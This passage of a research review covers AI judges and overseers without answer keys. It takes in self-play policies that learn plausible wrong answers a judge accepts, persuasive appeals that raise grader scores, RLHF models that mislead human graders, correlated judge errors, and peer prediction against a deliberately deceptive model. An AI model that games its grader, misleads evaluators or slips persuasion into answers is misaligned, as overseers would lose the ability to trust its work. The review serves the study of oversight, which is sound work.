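| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 0.27 → 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 0.21 → 0.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% → 55% | 0.31 → 0.09 |

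A larger judge helped little because the small judge, a 4B model, could already solve 93% of the problems. It still accepted most wrong answers to them. Zhou argues that a judge shown a finished answer scores how plausible it seems, so a larger model that judges the same way also leaves its greater ability unused.

The policy's new errors also fooled Llama and Gemma, which come from different companies and which it had never trained against. Training a Qwen policy against the Llama judge from the start also left a gap of about 0.40.

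The panel accepted an answer only if all three judges did. After training, the judges individually accepted 90.6%, 56.8% and 91.8% of the wrong answers. With rates this high, the panel would have accepted 47% of them even if the judges' errors had been independent. It actually accepted 55% for this seed and 65% on average over the three seeds. The judges all responded to plausibility, so the policy could sway all three at once by making its answers more plausible. After training, a unanimous acceptance raised the chance that an answer was right only from 20% to 23%.

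Using the panel's verdict as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. A 14B judge that was not used in the training also accepted more of them, rising from 56% to 85%.

Zhou also told the judge to recompute the solution itself and to reject when uncertain. On the 128-question subset, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers, compared with 89% under the ordinary prompt. The output format may be part of the reason. The ordinary prompt already included an instruction to solve the problem independently, but it required only a short structured reply with the score first and the explanation last, and the judge could write at most 256 tokens. A model that follows that order gives its score before writing any calculation. The prompt also included the instruction to "never assign zero merely because no answer key is shown", which may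 have encouraged leniency.

### Committing to an answer first

The remedy is to have the judge write "My answer:" followed by its own result before comparing that result with the candidate answer, which it can still see. It accepts the candidate only if the two match. On the same 128 questions, this commit-first procedure cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. A Llama judge that used it accepted 3.5% of wrong answers, and its discrimination rose from 0.08 to 0.91.

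Zhou also tried blind solving, in which the judge solves the problem without seeing the candidate answer and a program compares the two answers. On the full test set, the 4B judge accepted 97% of the right answers and about 1% of the wrong ones, before and after self-play. If 20% of candidate answers are right, an accepted answer is right about 96% of the time, compared with 21% under ordinary judging.

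The reason for the low false-positive rate is simple. Suppose the candidate answer is wrong. The judge accepts it only if its own answer is identical, and in that case its own answer is wrong too. It can therefore accept wrong candidates no more often than it makes mistakes on those questions:

FPR ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy

For any judge that commits to an answer and accepts only exact matches, an accuracy of 0.93 gives a cap of 0.07. But if the candidate influences the answer the judge commits to, the judge will make more mistakes than it would alone, so its accuracy alone no longer gives the right cap. The cap also depends on the judge's accuracy on the questions the policy got wrong, which may be harder than average.

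The measured rate was well below the cap because a judge that makes a mistake must also make the same mistake as the policy:

FPR = the judge's error rate × the chance that its error matches the candidate's

With a rate of 0.012 and an error rate of 0.07, the judge's errors matched the policy's roughly one time in six.

Zhou concludes from the recompute test that seeing the candidate answer anchored the judge, because the judge's false-positive rate of 0.719 was ten times the cap for an independent solver. That follows only if the judge recomputed the answer and compared it with the candidate, as instructed. A judge that skipped the calculation would also exceed the cap, and committing to an answer first might help mainly by making the judge do the calculation.

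*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this simpler explanation. Three language models judged bare answers to 40 competition-maths questions. Their verdicts were right 55% of the time when they had to respond immediately, and 85% of the time when they could first write up to 256 tokens of working. The candidate answer was visible throughout, and the models were not asked to commit to an answer of their own. The researchers had chosen the questions so that about half of the immediate verdicts would be wrong, which exaggerates the improvement. Both explanations give an overseer reason to make the judge write its own answer first, which prevents it from skipping the calculation or starting from the candidate's answer.

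The blind-solving verdict also stayed reliable as a training reward. Zhou repeated the self-play loop with it, and over three seeds the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This reward stopped the inflation, but the policy's accuracy at maths stayed flat.

### Code, competition maths and a second policy

The main experiment's obvious weakness is that it suppressed reasoning, so the replications that left reasoning on are important. In one, Qwen3-1.7B wrote programs for 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of coding tasks, and judged them itself. The audit labels came from hidden tests. Before any training, about 30% of the programs were correct, and the pass rate exceeded accuracy by 0.275. A panel of three judges unanimously accepted 16% of the wrong programs, 2.4 times as many as expected if the judges' errors were independent.

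For code, Zhou had the model write 16 programs per problem and the judge pick one, rather than training the policy. Like training, this selection favours whatever the judge rates highly. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate grew from 20 percentage points with one program to 59 with sixteen, while the share of chosen programs that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

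The wording of the prompt could affect the verdicts more than whether the programs were correct. With a strict prompt, a Llama judge accepted none of the wrong programs but only 10% of the correct ones. With a more balanced prompt, it accepted 92% of the wrong programs and 97% of the correct ones. Its discrimination was 0.10 or less with both prompts.

On 30 problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, Zhou repeated the selection test with Ministral-3-8B, which judged 16 of its own answers to each problem. The gap reached 0.35. This result is less reliable because 21% of the model's outputs broke off early and a program could not find a final answer in 32%. On the clean outputs alone, the gap for a single answer was 0.14.

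Zhou also repeated the full self-play loop on GSM8K with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. In three of five seeds, the pass rate again became inflated, rising from about 0.65 to between 0.81 and 0.86 while accuracy stayed near 0.24. In the other two, the pass rate fell slightly, from 0.65 to 0.60 and 0.64, and the false-positive rate did not rise. Training against such a judge therefore makes inflation likely but not certain, so an overseer who sees no inflation in one run cannot assume the next will be safe.

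Outputs became longer in the three inflated runs, but the Qwen policy's accepted wrong answers had become shorter, so length is a poor warning sign. A blind-solving Qwen judge kept its false-positive rate near 0.5% in all three seeds where Zhou used it as the reward. It had reasoning switched on and could write 2,048 tokens, eight times the ordinary judge's limit, so some of its advantage may again come from the extra computation.

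### Where committing first fails

A judge that commits to its own answer rejects a correct candidate answer whenever its own is wrong, so its true-positive rate falls along with its ability. If it solves 30% of a set of questions, it will accept only about 30% of the correct answers to them.

In the coding test, Zhou had judges sketch their own solution before scoring a program. With 16 programs to choose from, this reduced the 8B judge's gap from 0.38 to 0.23, but increased the 1.7B judge's gap from 0.59 to 0.64 because most of its own solutions were wrong. The 14B judge did no better than the 8B one. Even with a capable judge, a sizeable gap remained, partly because two correct programs can look different, so the exact-match argument no longer applies.

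An overseer can reasonably choose a judge by its test scores on similar problems, provided the judge receives its own answer to each question as a reference. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models in *Do Before You Judge* and found that solving a question correctly was only weakly related to judging other models' answers to it well. All eleven accepted more answers than were right, by 11 to 22 percentage points on average. When each judge received its own answer, the correlation between solving and judging rose by 0.35 on average. Choosing a judge this way doesn't help with questions that no available model can solve.

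The protection also weakens when the judge and the policy make the same errors. If a judge solves 70% of the questions and its mistakes match the policy's one time in six, it accepts 5% of wrong answers. If they match four times in five, it accepts 24%. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so every mistake matches and the judge accepts 30%.

The extreme case is a policy that supplies its own reference answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the key was the majority answer among a model's own attempts. Within about 260 training steps, the reward's accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 while the reward kept rising. Zhou's blind-solving runs lasted two rounds, too few to rule out a similar drop over longer training.

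The method also needs answers that a program can compare. Good research plans and summaries can differ widely, and a judge that rejected every plan unlike its own would be useless. Comparing plans more loosely brings back the judgement of plausibility that the method was meant to avoid. Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to a rubric or to tests it can run, but leaves this to future work. A judge's own answer may also be incomplete. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge questions without the source text, it caught 71% of the errors on questions where any one of several answers would do, but only 53% on questions that required a complete list.

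### Persuasive phrases

Zhou's policy learned to make convincing errors through training. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, used a cruder method, adding a persuasive sentence to solutions that were already wrong. GPT-4o wrote the faulty solutions for up to 540 questions from six maths test sets. Fourteen judges scored each solution from 0 to 5, with and without one of seven kinds of appeal, such as flattery, a claim that an expert had checked the work, or a reminder that the judge had approved similar reasoning before.

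The researchers analysed four of the judges in detail, which gave 24 combinations of judge and test set for each appeal. Mentioning the effort behind a solution raised the average score in 23 of them, appealing to the judge's past verdicts did so in 22, and asking for pity did so in only seven. The largest rise was 8%, from 3.88 to 4.19, in GPT-3.5's average on one test set after an appeal to its past verdicts. Most effects were much smaller, and the researchers counted any rise as a success. Some appeals did not raise GPT-4o's scores, and it gave lower scores when a solution claimed that most people agreed with it.

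Larger models were not reliably harder to sway. Telling a judge to ignore persuasion helped against only some appeals. Asking it to reason step by step tended to increase the effect, because the judge repeated the persuasive claim in its reasoning. Combining two appeals raised one judge's average by up to 10.6%.

Even without any persuasion, GPT-3.5 gave the wrong solutions about 4 out of 5, and GPT-4o gave them about 3. Some of that may be fair partial credit for a solution with a single slip, but such generous scores for wrong work are more worrying than the increases from persuasion. A developer can also remove sentences that address the grader, whereas Zhou's wrong answers contained nothing comparable to remove. A commit-first judge checking a final number should be immune to both persuasive phrases and wrong answers like Zhou's, as long as the phrases do not affect its own calculation,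 but neither study tested persuasion against such a judge.

### People as graders

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported the same pattern with human graders two years before Zhou's study. The researchers trained one model to answer questions about the long stories in QuALITY and another to write programs for APPS, a set of coding problems. Each model's reward was a stand-in for human approval. For the stories, the reward came from a reward model, trained in one version on verdicts about similar arguments and in another on general preferences. For the programs, it depended on whether the code passed the two easiest tests. People then judged answers from before and after training. The 35 readers had three minutes per question, the ten programmers had ten minutes, and the researchers paid both groups more for correct verdicts.

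People approved more answers after training, but hardly more of the answers were correct. The table shows the share of wrong answers that people accepted, on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

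The readers found the trained model's invented evidence more convincing and its arguments more consistent. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the graders wrote. The programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs, so lack of effort does not explain the change. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

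Later work has cast doubt on what caused this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the training had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. The policy could therefore rarely find the right answer. The reward models were not given the story at all, so they could not have recognised a right answer if the policy had found one.

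Chandna and colleagues then reran the version with the general reward model, giving both models the full story. They also used a newer policy model and let it reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the full story accounts for most of the improvement. In the original setup, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose. It did not fall in this rerun with shortened stories, which suggests that the shortening alone did not cause the earlier fall. They did not rerun the other two versions or repeat the human grading, so it is unknown whether people would still be misled after the repairs.

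Wen and colleagues replied to the critique in the version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that shortened inputs are common in training software, and that they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. The original paper presented its training as standard practice and mentioned neither restriction. The higher false-positive rates still measure how people judged those answers, but they are weak evidence about what ordinary training does.

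The dispute also bears on Zhou's result, because in both experiments the policy had little chance of earning a reward by being right. It could not reason in one and could not read the story in the other. Where the policy could learn to be right, as in the repaired version, reward and accuracy rose together. An overseer should therefore worry most about tasks near the limit of a system's ability.

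Two studies from 2026 tested how much an AI system's explanations help people judge its answers without an answer key. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most of the graduates could not solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong.

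| What people saw besides the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.06 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.16 |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.15 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.21 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.21 |

People shown arguments on both sides, a simple relative of debate, accepted the fewest wrong answers. But people shown the full reasoning were just as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and every kind of explanation did better than none. These results don't support the researchers' conclusion that only the arguments on both sides really helped people tell right from wrong. With 25 people per condition, even the largest of these differences could be due to chance.

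Zhu and colleagues asked nineteen undergraduates who had passed a maths placement test to judge answers to competition problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. The small drop may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the justification helped them.

The same researchers found that training can make justifications worse at exposing errors. They used language models as graders and looked at wrong GSM8K answers that a grader had accepted before seeing any justification. When the graders then read justifications from one small model, they caught 72% of these errors, compared with 60% after that model was trained with DPO on preference pairs. People who can solve the problem lose little by doing so before they read the model's argument, but others must rely on an argument that training may have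 made more convincing.

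## Several graders and no key

An overseer who cannot trust one grader's verdict can ask several graders and see how often they agree. If the graders make mistakes independently, the overseer can estimate each one's accuracy from agreement rates alone. Language models often make the same mistakes, which makes their agreement much less informative.

### Five anaesthetists and 45 patients

Doctors often have to classify patients without ever learning the correct category. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates anyway. In its data, five anaesthetists read a standard form about each of 45 patients and rated the patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale. One of them rated every patient three times, several weeks apart, so each patient had seven ratings. *Statistical Models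 for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) reanalysed these data.

The procedure starts with a rough guess about each patient, such as the share of the seven ratings that fell in each category. It then alternates between two steps:

1. Treat the guesses as the truth, and work out how common each category is and how often each anaesthetist mistakes one category for another.
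2. Use those error rates to revise the guess about each patient, giving more weight to anaesthetists who seem to make few mistakes.

The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. On this data, Pullin and colleagues found almost no doubt about the categories of 40 of the 45 patients. One of the other five had a 60% chance of being in category 2 and a 40% chance of being in category 1. They estimated that all five anaesthetists were fairly accurate and that most of their errors were off by a single point on the scale.

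These estimates assume that errors in different ratings are independent, given the patient's true category. That may not hold here, because a mistake on a patient's form could mislead all five anaesthetists, and the one who supplied three of the seven ratings may have repeated the same errors. Nobody had the true categories, so nobody could check how much this affected the estimates.

### Accuracy from agreement alone

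The simplest case has three graders who accept or reject answers. Suppose that each grader is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, and that their errors are independent. Graders 1 and 2, with accuracies a₁ and a₂, agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement₁₂ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Let q₁₂ be twice this agreement minus one. The expression then simplifies to a product:

q₁₂ = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

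The same holds for the other two pairs. Multiplying q₁₂ by q₁₃ and dividing by q₂₃ cancels the terms for graders 2 and 3:

(2a₁ − 1)² = q₁₂q₁₃ / q₂₃

If the accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of answers, so the three values of q are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The formula gives 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. The square root is 0.8, so the first grader's accuracy is 0.9. The overseer can find the other two accuracies the same way. Two graders would not be enough, because accuracies of 0.98 and 0.75 would also produce 74% agreement.

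But 0.64 also has a negative square root, −0.8, which gives an accuracy of 0.1. Graders with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 agree as often as graders with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, because reversing every verdict leaves the agreements unchanged. The agreement rates therefore narrow the accuracies to these two sets but don't determine which is correct.

To choose between the two solutions, the overseer has to assume that the graders do better than chance. In this example, assuming this about one grader is enough, because the positive values of q mean that all three are better than chance or all three are worse. Pullin and colleagues build the assumption into their software as a weak prior belief that a rater picks the correct category about 60% of the time. The assumption is usually reasonable, but it can fail on questions where a common misconception misleads most graders, and the overseer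 would then mistake the worst graders for the best.

### Shared mistakes

Now suppose three graders are each 70% accurate and always make the same mistakes. They agree on every answer, so every q is 1 and the formula gives each grader an accuracy of 100%.

The formula is also misleading if only two of the graders share their mistakes. Suppose all three are 70% accurate, but graders 1 and 2 always give the same answer, while grader 3 errs independently. Grader 3 then agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and the formula gives graders 1 and 2 an accuracy of 100% and grader 3 an accuracy of 58%. An overseer who weighted the votes by these estimates would ignore the only independent opinion. Paying graders for agreement would have a similar flaw, which peer prediction tries to avoid.

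Asking the same grader again adds little for the same reason. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small judges scored each response three times. Llama-3-8B was more consistent than Qwen2.5-7B (97.3% against 92.3%), but its scores followed human ratings less closely. On mathematics, its correlation with the human ratings was only 0.03, compared with 0.51 for Qwen. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns that Cronbach's alpha, a standard reliability statistic, can rise because errors cluster, so a higher alpha doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate judge.

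### How often language models err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above the random rate is expected, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But accurate models also chose the same wrong option more often than weak ones did, even after the researchers allowed for shared developers.

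A judge that settles on its own answer before grading accepts wrong answers when they match its own. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others, the grades overstated the accuracy of weaker models and understated that of stronger ones.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more similar as models improve. They compared 130 models, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They also had nine judges mark free-text answers without a key, and the judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama got more of the multiple-choice versions of the questions right (51% against 41%).

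Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much shared errors reduce a panel's accuracy. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority as the truth. If the models' errors had been independent, the panel's majority vote should have been right about 94% of the time, allowing for some pairs being harder than others. It was right on 72% of the 1,000 pairs, about the same as the best single judge. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the roughly 99.98% expected if their errors were independent.

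To summarise such results, researchers often convert a panel into an equivalent number of independent judges. The correlation between two judges' errors is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the judges always err on the same items. With n judges and an average correlation of ρ, the conversion is:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The 2.2 figure describes how much averaging steadies the panel's measured error rate, so it does not mean that any two judges could replace the nine.

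Dawid and Skene's method was right on 70.7% of the pairs, slightly less than a simple majority vote, though on another dataset it gained 0.8 points. Having the judges reason step by step raised their correlation to 0.456. Some of their errors may have been defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

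*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models as judges. The judges had to pick the better of two responses. The table shows results for 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test set for such judges.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority vote right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
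| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| The five open models and six frontier models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The strongest judges had the most correlated errors, although they came from three different companies. On a second dataset, about safety, their errors had a correlation of 0.60, but the Gemini models were barely more correlated than the open ones. The mixed panel had the highest effective number of judges and still performed worse than the three strongest judges, so an overseer should not choose a panel for its independence alone.

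Judges whose errors are more correlated can also make fewer mistakes together. Two judges that each err on 8% of pairs, with a correlation of 0.56, are both wrong on about 5% of pairs. Two that each err on 34%, with a correlation of 0.20, are both wrong on about 16%. Stronger judges make fewer mistakes together, but a second opinion from one of them catches a smaller share of the first judge's mistakes.

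Wrong labels can make judges' errors look shared, because every judge that gives the correct verdict is marked wrong. Hossain and colleagues used the second version of RewardBench, which Kohli had avoided because language models supplied some of its labels. If 4% of the labels were wrong, judges whose real errors were independent could appear to be 92% accurate with an error correlation of 0.44. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random barely changed the correlation among the open models. But those models err so often that a few wrong labels have little effect on their correlation, so the test doesn't show how label errors affect the strongest judges. Wrong labels may therefore explain part of the rise in correlation with capability, both here and in the two 2025 studies.

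Zhou's policy fooled the panel of judges from three families. Label errors cannot explain this, because most of the policy's answers were plainly wrong. The judges' acceptances of wrong answers correlated at 0.29 to 0.38.

Graders that share errors can still rank systems fairly well. In *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), twelve models scored one another's answers without a key. Each model's average score from the others correlated with its true accuracy at 0.90 on TruthfulQA and 0.87 on GSM8K. If all the judges are too lenient by a similar amount, every score rises but the ranking can stay the same. An overseer may then learn which system is better without learning how often either is right. The study also used familiar public test sets and did not train any model to please the others.

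### What disagreement can prove

An overseer can draw some conclusions without assuming that the graders are independent. Suppose two graders accept or reject the same 100 answers and disagree on 30. On each of those 30, exactly one grader is right. Even if both are right on the other 70, they give only 170 correct verdicts in total, so they cannot both be more than 85% accurate. An overseer who requires 90% accuracy then knows that at least one grader falls short, but not which one. If the two had agreed on all 100 answers, any accuracy from 0% to 100% would still be possible.

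*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this asymmetry into a general method. A program computes every combination of scores the graders could have, given how they agreed and disagreed. If no combination meets the overseer's minimum standard, the program raises an alarm. As *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) explains, the combinations include those in which graders share errors, so the alarm does not require the graders' errors to be independent. The lack of an alarm proves little, since three identical graders would never trigger one.

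Agreement rates can also reveal that the independence assumption is false. Suppose grader 1 agrees with each of the other two on 90% of answers, and those two agree with each other on 80%. The three-grader formula gives (2a₁ − 1)² = 1.07, which would require an accuracy above 100%. Unless chance variation in a small sample explains this result, the graders' errors are not independent and symmetric. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) develops an algebraic test that can detect this kind of problem. It also concludes that, without an answer key or some other trusted signal, such methods can show only that an evaluation is logically consistent, not that it is true.

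### What a hundred checked answers add

An overseer who can get even a few trusted labels can learn much of what agreement leaves open. Suppose an expert checks 100 answers drawn at random, and the overseer compares the results with a grader's verdicts. The standard error of the grader's measured accuracy is:

√(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / 100)

With 100 labels, the measured accuracy of a grader that is 80% accurate has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so it will usually be within 8 points of the true accuracy. Halving that margin takes 400 labels.

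A hundred labels are easily enough to tell whether a grader is 90% or 10% accurate, and so whether "right" and "wrong" have been swapped. They are also enough to reveal that the three identical graders that look perfect make mistakes. Those graders err on 30% of answers, so even ten checks would have a 97% chance of finding at least one mistake.

The overseer can usually detect strongly shared errors too. If two graders are each 90% accurate and their errors are independent, they should both be wrong on about one answer in 100. With an error correlation of 0.56, they would both be wrong on about six. Four or more joint errors would appear in 2% of 100-answer samples if the errors were independent, but in about 86% at that correlation. At a correlation of 0.2, they would appear in only about 31%, so the overseer would often miss the correlation.

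Rare errors are harder to find. A fault that affects one answer in 200 has a 61% chance of not appearing among 100 checked answers, and a sample of 100 with no errors is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. A sample of this size also cannot reliably distinguish an 80% accurate grader from an 85% accurate one.

Estimates of the false-positive rate are even less precise, because they use only the wrong answers. If a system is right 90% of the time, 100 random checks will include about ten wrong answers. With so few, a true rate of 0.3 could easily be measured as anything from near zero to almost 0.6. An overseer who mainly wants to know how far to trust an acceptance can check 100 accepted answers instead. On verdicts like Kohli's unanimous ones, that would measure the 9% error rate to within about six points.

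Labels can measure shared errors without showing how to correct for them. Hossain and colleagues found that dropping one cluster of similar judges would have corrected 104 of the 319 wrong majority votes on RewardBench. But when they used 100 labelled examples to choose a voting rule for each of eight factual datasets, the result was a plain majority vote every time.

Results from a sample also apply only to the kind of answers it was drawn from, so an overseer who keeps training a system, as Zhou did, needs to check new answers as the system changes.

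## Peer prediction, which rewards answers that help predict other answers

If an overseer pays graders for agreeing with one another, each has a reason to say whatever the others will probably say. A customer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller will still expect the next customer to be satisfied, so a reward for agreement encourages her to hide the complaint. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) addressed this problem in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* with a method called peer prediction. It turns each person's answer into a forecast of what somebody else will say and pays for the accuracy of the forecast, so nobody needs to know the correct answer.

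### Turning an answer into a forecast

Peer prediction uses a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters expect to score highest by stating their true beliefs. The simplest is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. A forecast that gave that outcome 80% scores ln 0.8 = −0.22, and one that gave it 20% scores ln 0.2 = −1.61.

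In an example from Miller and colleagues, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. Good products satisfy 85% of customers and bad ones 45%, so 65% of customers are satisfied overall. A dissatisfied customer should estimate a 54% chance that the next customer is satisfied. Because that is still more than half, she would claim to be satisfied if she were paid for matching the next report.

Under peer prediction she reports only her own experience, and whoever runs the scheme calculates the forecast. Her honest report leads to a forecast of 54% and an expected score of −0.69. If she falsely reports being satisfied, the forecast becomes 71%, which is too high given what she knows, and her expected score falls to −0.75. She therefore scores higher by complaining, even though most customers won't complain.

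Many later versions subtract the score that the forecast would have received without her answer:

reward = log P(other's answer | this answer) − log P(other's answer)

She cannot influence the second term, so subtracting it doesn't change her incentives. The reward is positive if her answer made the other person's answer easier to predict, and negative if her answer made it harder. With natural logarithms, the reward is measured in nats.

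### What an honest equilibrium promises

Suppose two respondents each say yes to half of a set of questions, and they agree on 80% of them. Knowing one respondent's answer raises the chance that the other gives the same answer from 0.5 to 0.8. A match scores ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 and a mismatch scores ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92. Honest answers score 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92 = 0.19 nats on average.

If one respondent inverts every answer while the other stays honest, they match only 20% of the time and the liar averages −0.64. Honesty is a Nash equilibrium here, meaning that neither respondent can do better by changing strategy while the other stays honest.

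The honest equilibrium does not rule out both respondents changing their answers together. If both invert their answers, they still agree 80% of the time and still earn 0.19. Inverting is also an equilibrium, because a respondent who returned to honesty alone would earn −0.64. Rewards based only on the answers, like agreement rates, therefore do not distinguish honest answers from inverted ones.

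If both always say yes, each answer is already certain, so neither helps to predict the other and both earn ln(1/1) = 0. But this assumes that the forecasts account for the new behaviour. If the operator keeps using the old probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, every match earns 0.47, and always saying yes earns more than twice as much as honesty. Early versions of peer prediction had this weakness. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof that with two respondents, one yes-or-no question and no other reports, some uninformative equilibrium always earns more than honesty.

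Honesty here means reporting what one believes. If two respondents share a misconception, peer prediction rewards them for reporting it.

Miller and colleagues' method requires knowing how people's answers are correlated, which they suggest estimating from past ratings. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum (2004) removes that requirement by asking each respondent for an answer and a prediction of how common each answer will be. It rewards accurate predictions and answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If everyone predicts 50% yes and 60% say yes, a yes scores ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 and a no scores ln(0.4/0.5) = −0.22. Honest answers have a higher expected score because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's, so someone who believes yes expects yes to be more common than the group predicts. The proof requires a very large group.

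### Language models as respondents and forecasters

In January 2026, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) applied peer prediction to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. The models they grade are called participants. Another model, the expert, makes the forecasts, although it may be far weaker than the participants. For each question, the procedure is:

1. Every participant writes an answer.
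2. One participant becomes the source, whose answer is being scored, and another becomes the target.
3. The expert gives a probability for the target's exact answer, once after reading the source's answer and once without it.
4. The source earns the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities.
5. The procedure repeats for every pair of participants and every expert, and each participant's score combines what it earned as a source.

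The expert is a language model, which assigns a probability to each successive token, so the researchers feed it the target's actual answer and add up the log probabilities. Because an answer can run to hundreds of words, most of the score depends on how predictable the reasoning is, not on the final answer. The prompt shows the expert three earlier questions with both the source's and the target's answers. The version without the source leaves out the source's earlier answers as well as the current one, so the difference between the two forecasts doesn't isolate the effect of the source's current answer.

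Two theorems support the method. The first assumes that all participants and experts share the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher reward. This is because the average reward equals the mutual information between two answers, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. Distorting answers cannot increase this information, but inverting every answer leaves it unchanged, so honesty may only tie for the highest reward. The proof also assumes that the experts adjust their forecasts to whatever strategy the participants use, which is also why always saying yes earned no reward.

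The second theorem allows beliefs to differ, provided that those of participants and experts are independent draws from one population and do not differ without limit. If there are enough participants and enough experts, then with probability 1 − δ no participant can gain more than a small amount ε by lying. Enough means:

number of each ≥ (16B/ε) × ln(B/ε + A/δ)

B limits how far beliefs vary and how strongly answers are associated, and A is the number of possible answers. With B = 1, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and four possible answers, the formula gives 720 participants and 720 experts. For free text of up to about 1,000 characters, it gives nearly 800,000 of each. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, so smaller groups may work. The training experiment had only four participants and one expert, so the case for peer prediction at that scale has to rest on the experiment's results rather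 than the theorem.

### Training with a very small expert

The training experiment used four copies of Llama-3.1-8B as participants, one of them instructed to lie. They answered questions from a pool of 37,079 in subjects ranging from mathematics to law. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which has 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as each participant. The researchers withheld the correct answers from the whole procedure and used them only to measure accuracy.

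They first trained a Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then restored most of the lost accuracy by training it with DPO on 120,000 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer to the same question. When they instead chose the pairs using an ordinary judge's ratings from 1 to 10, the model recovered less accuracy, even with a judge of 7 billion parameters.

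The result is impressive for such a small expert, though the task was easier than it sounds. Three of the four participants were honest copies of the original model. Whenever an honest answer outscored a lie, the damaged model was trained on that pair to answer as it had before the deceptive training. The expert only had to score existing honest answers above existing lies often enough.

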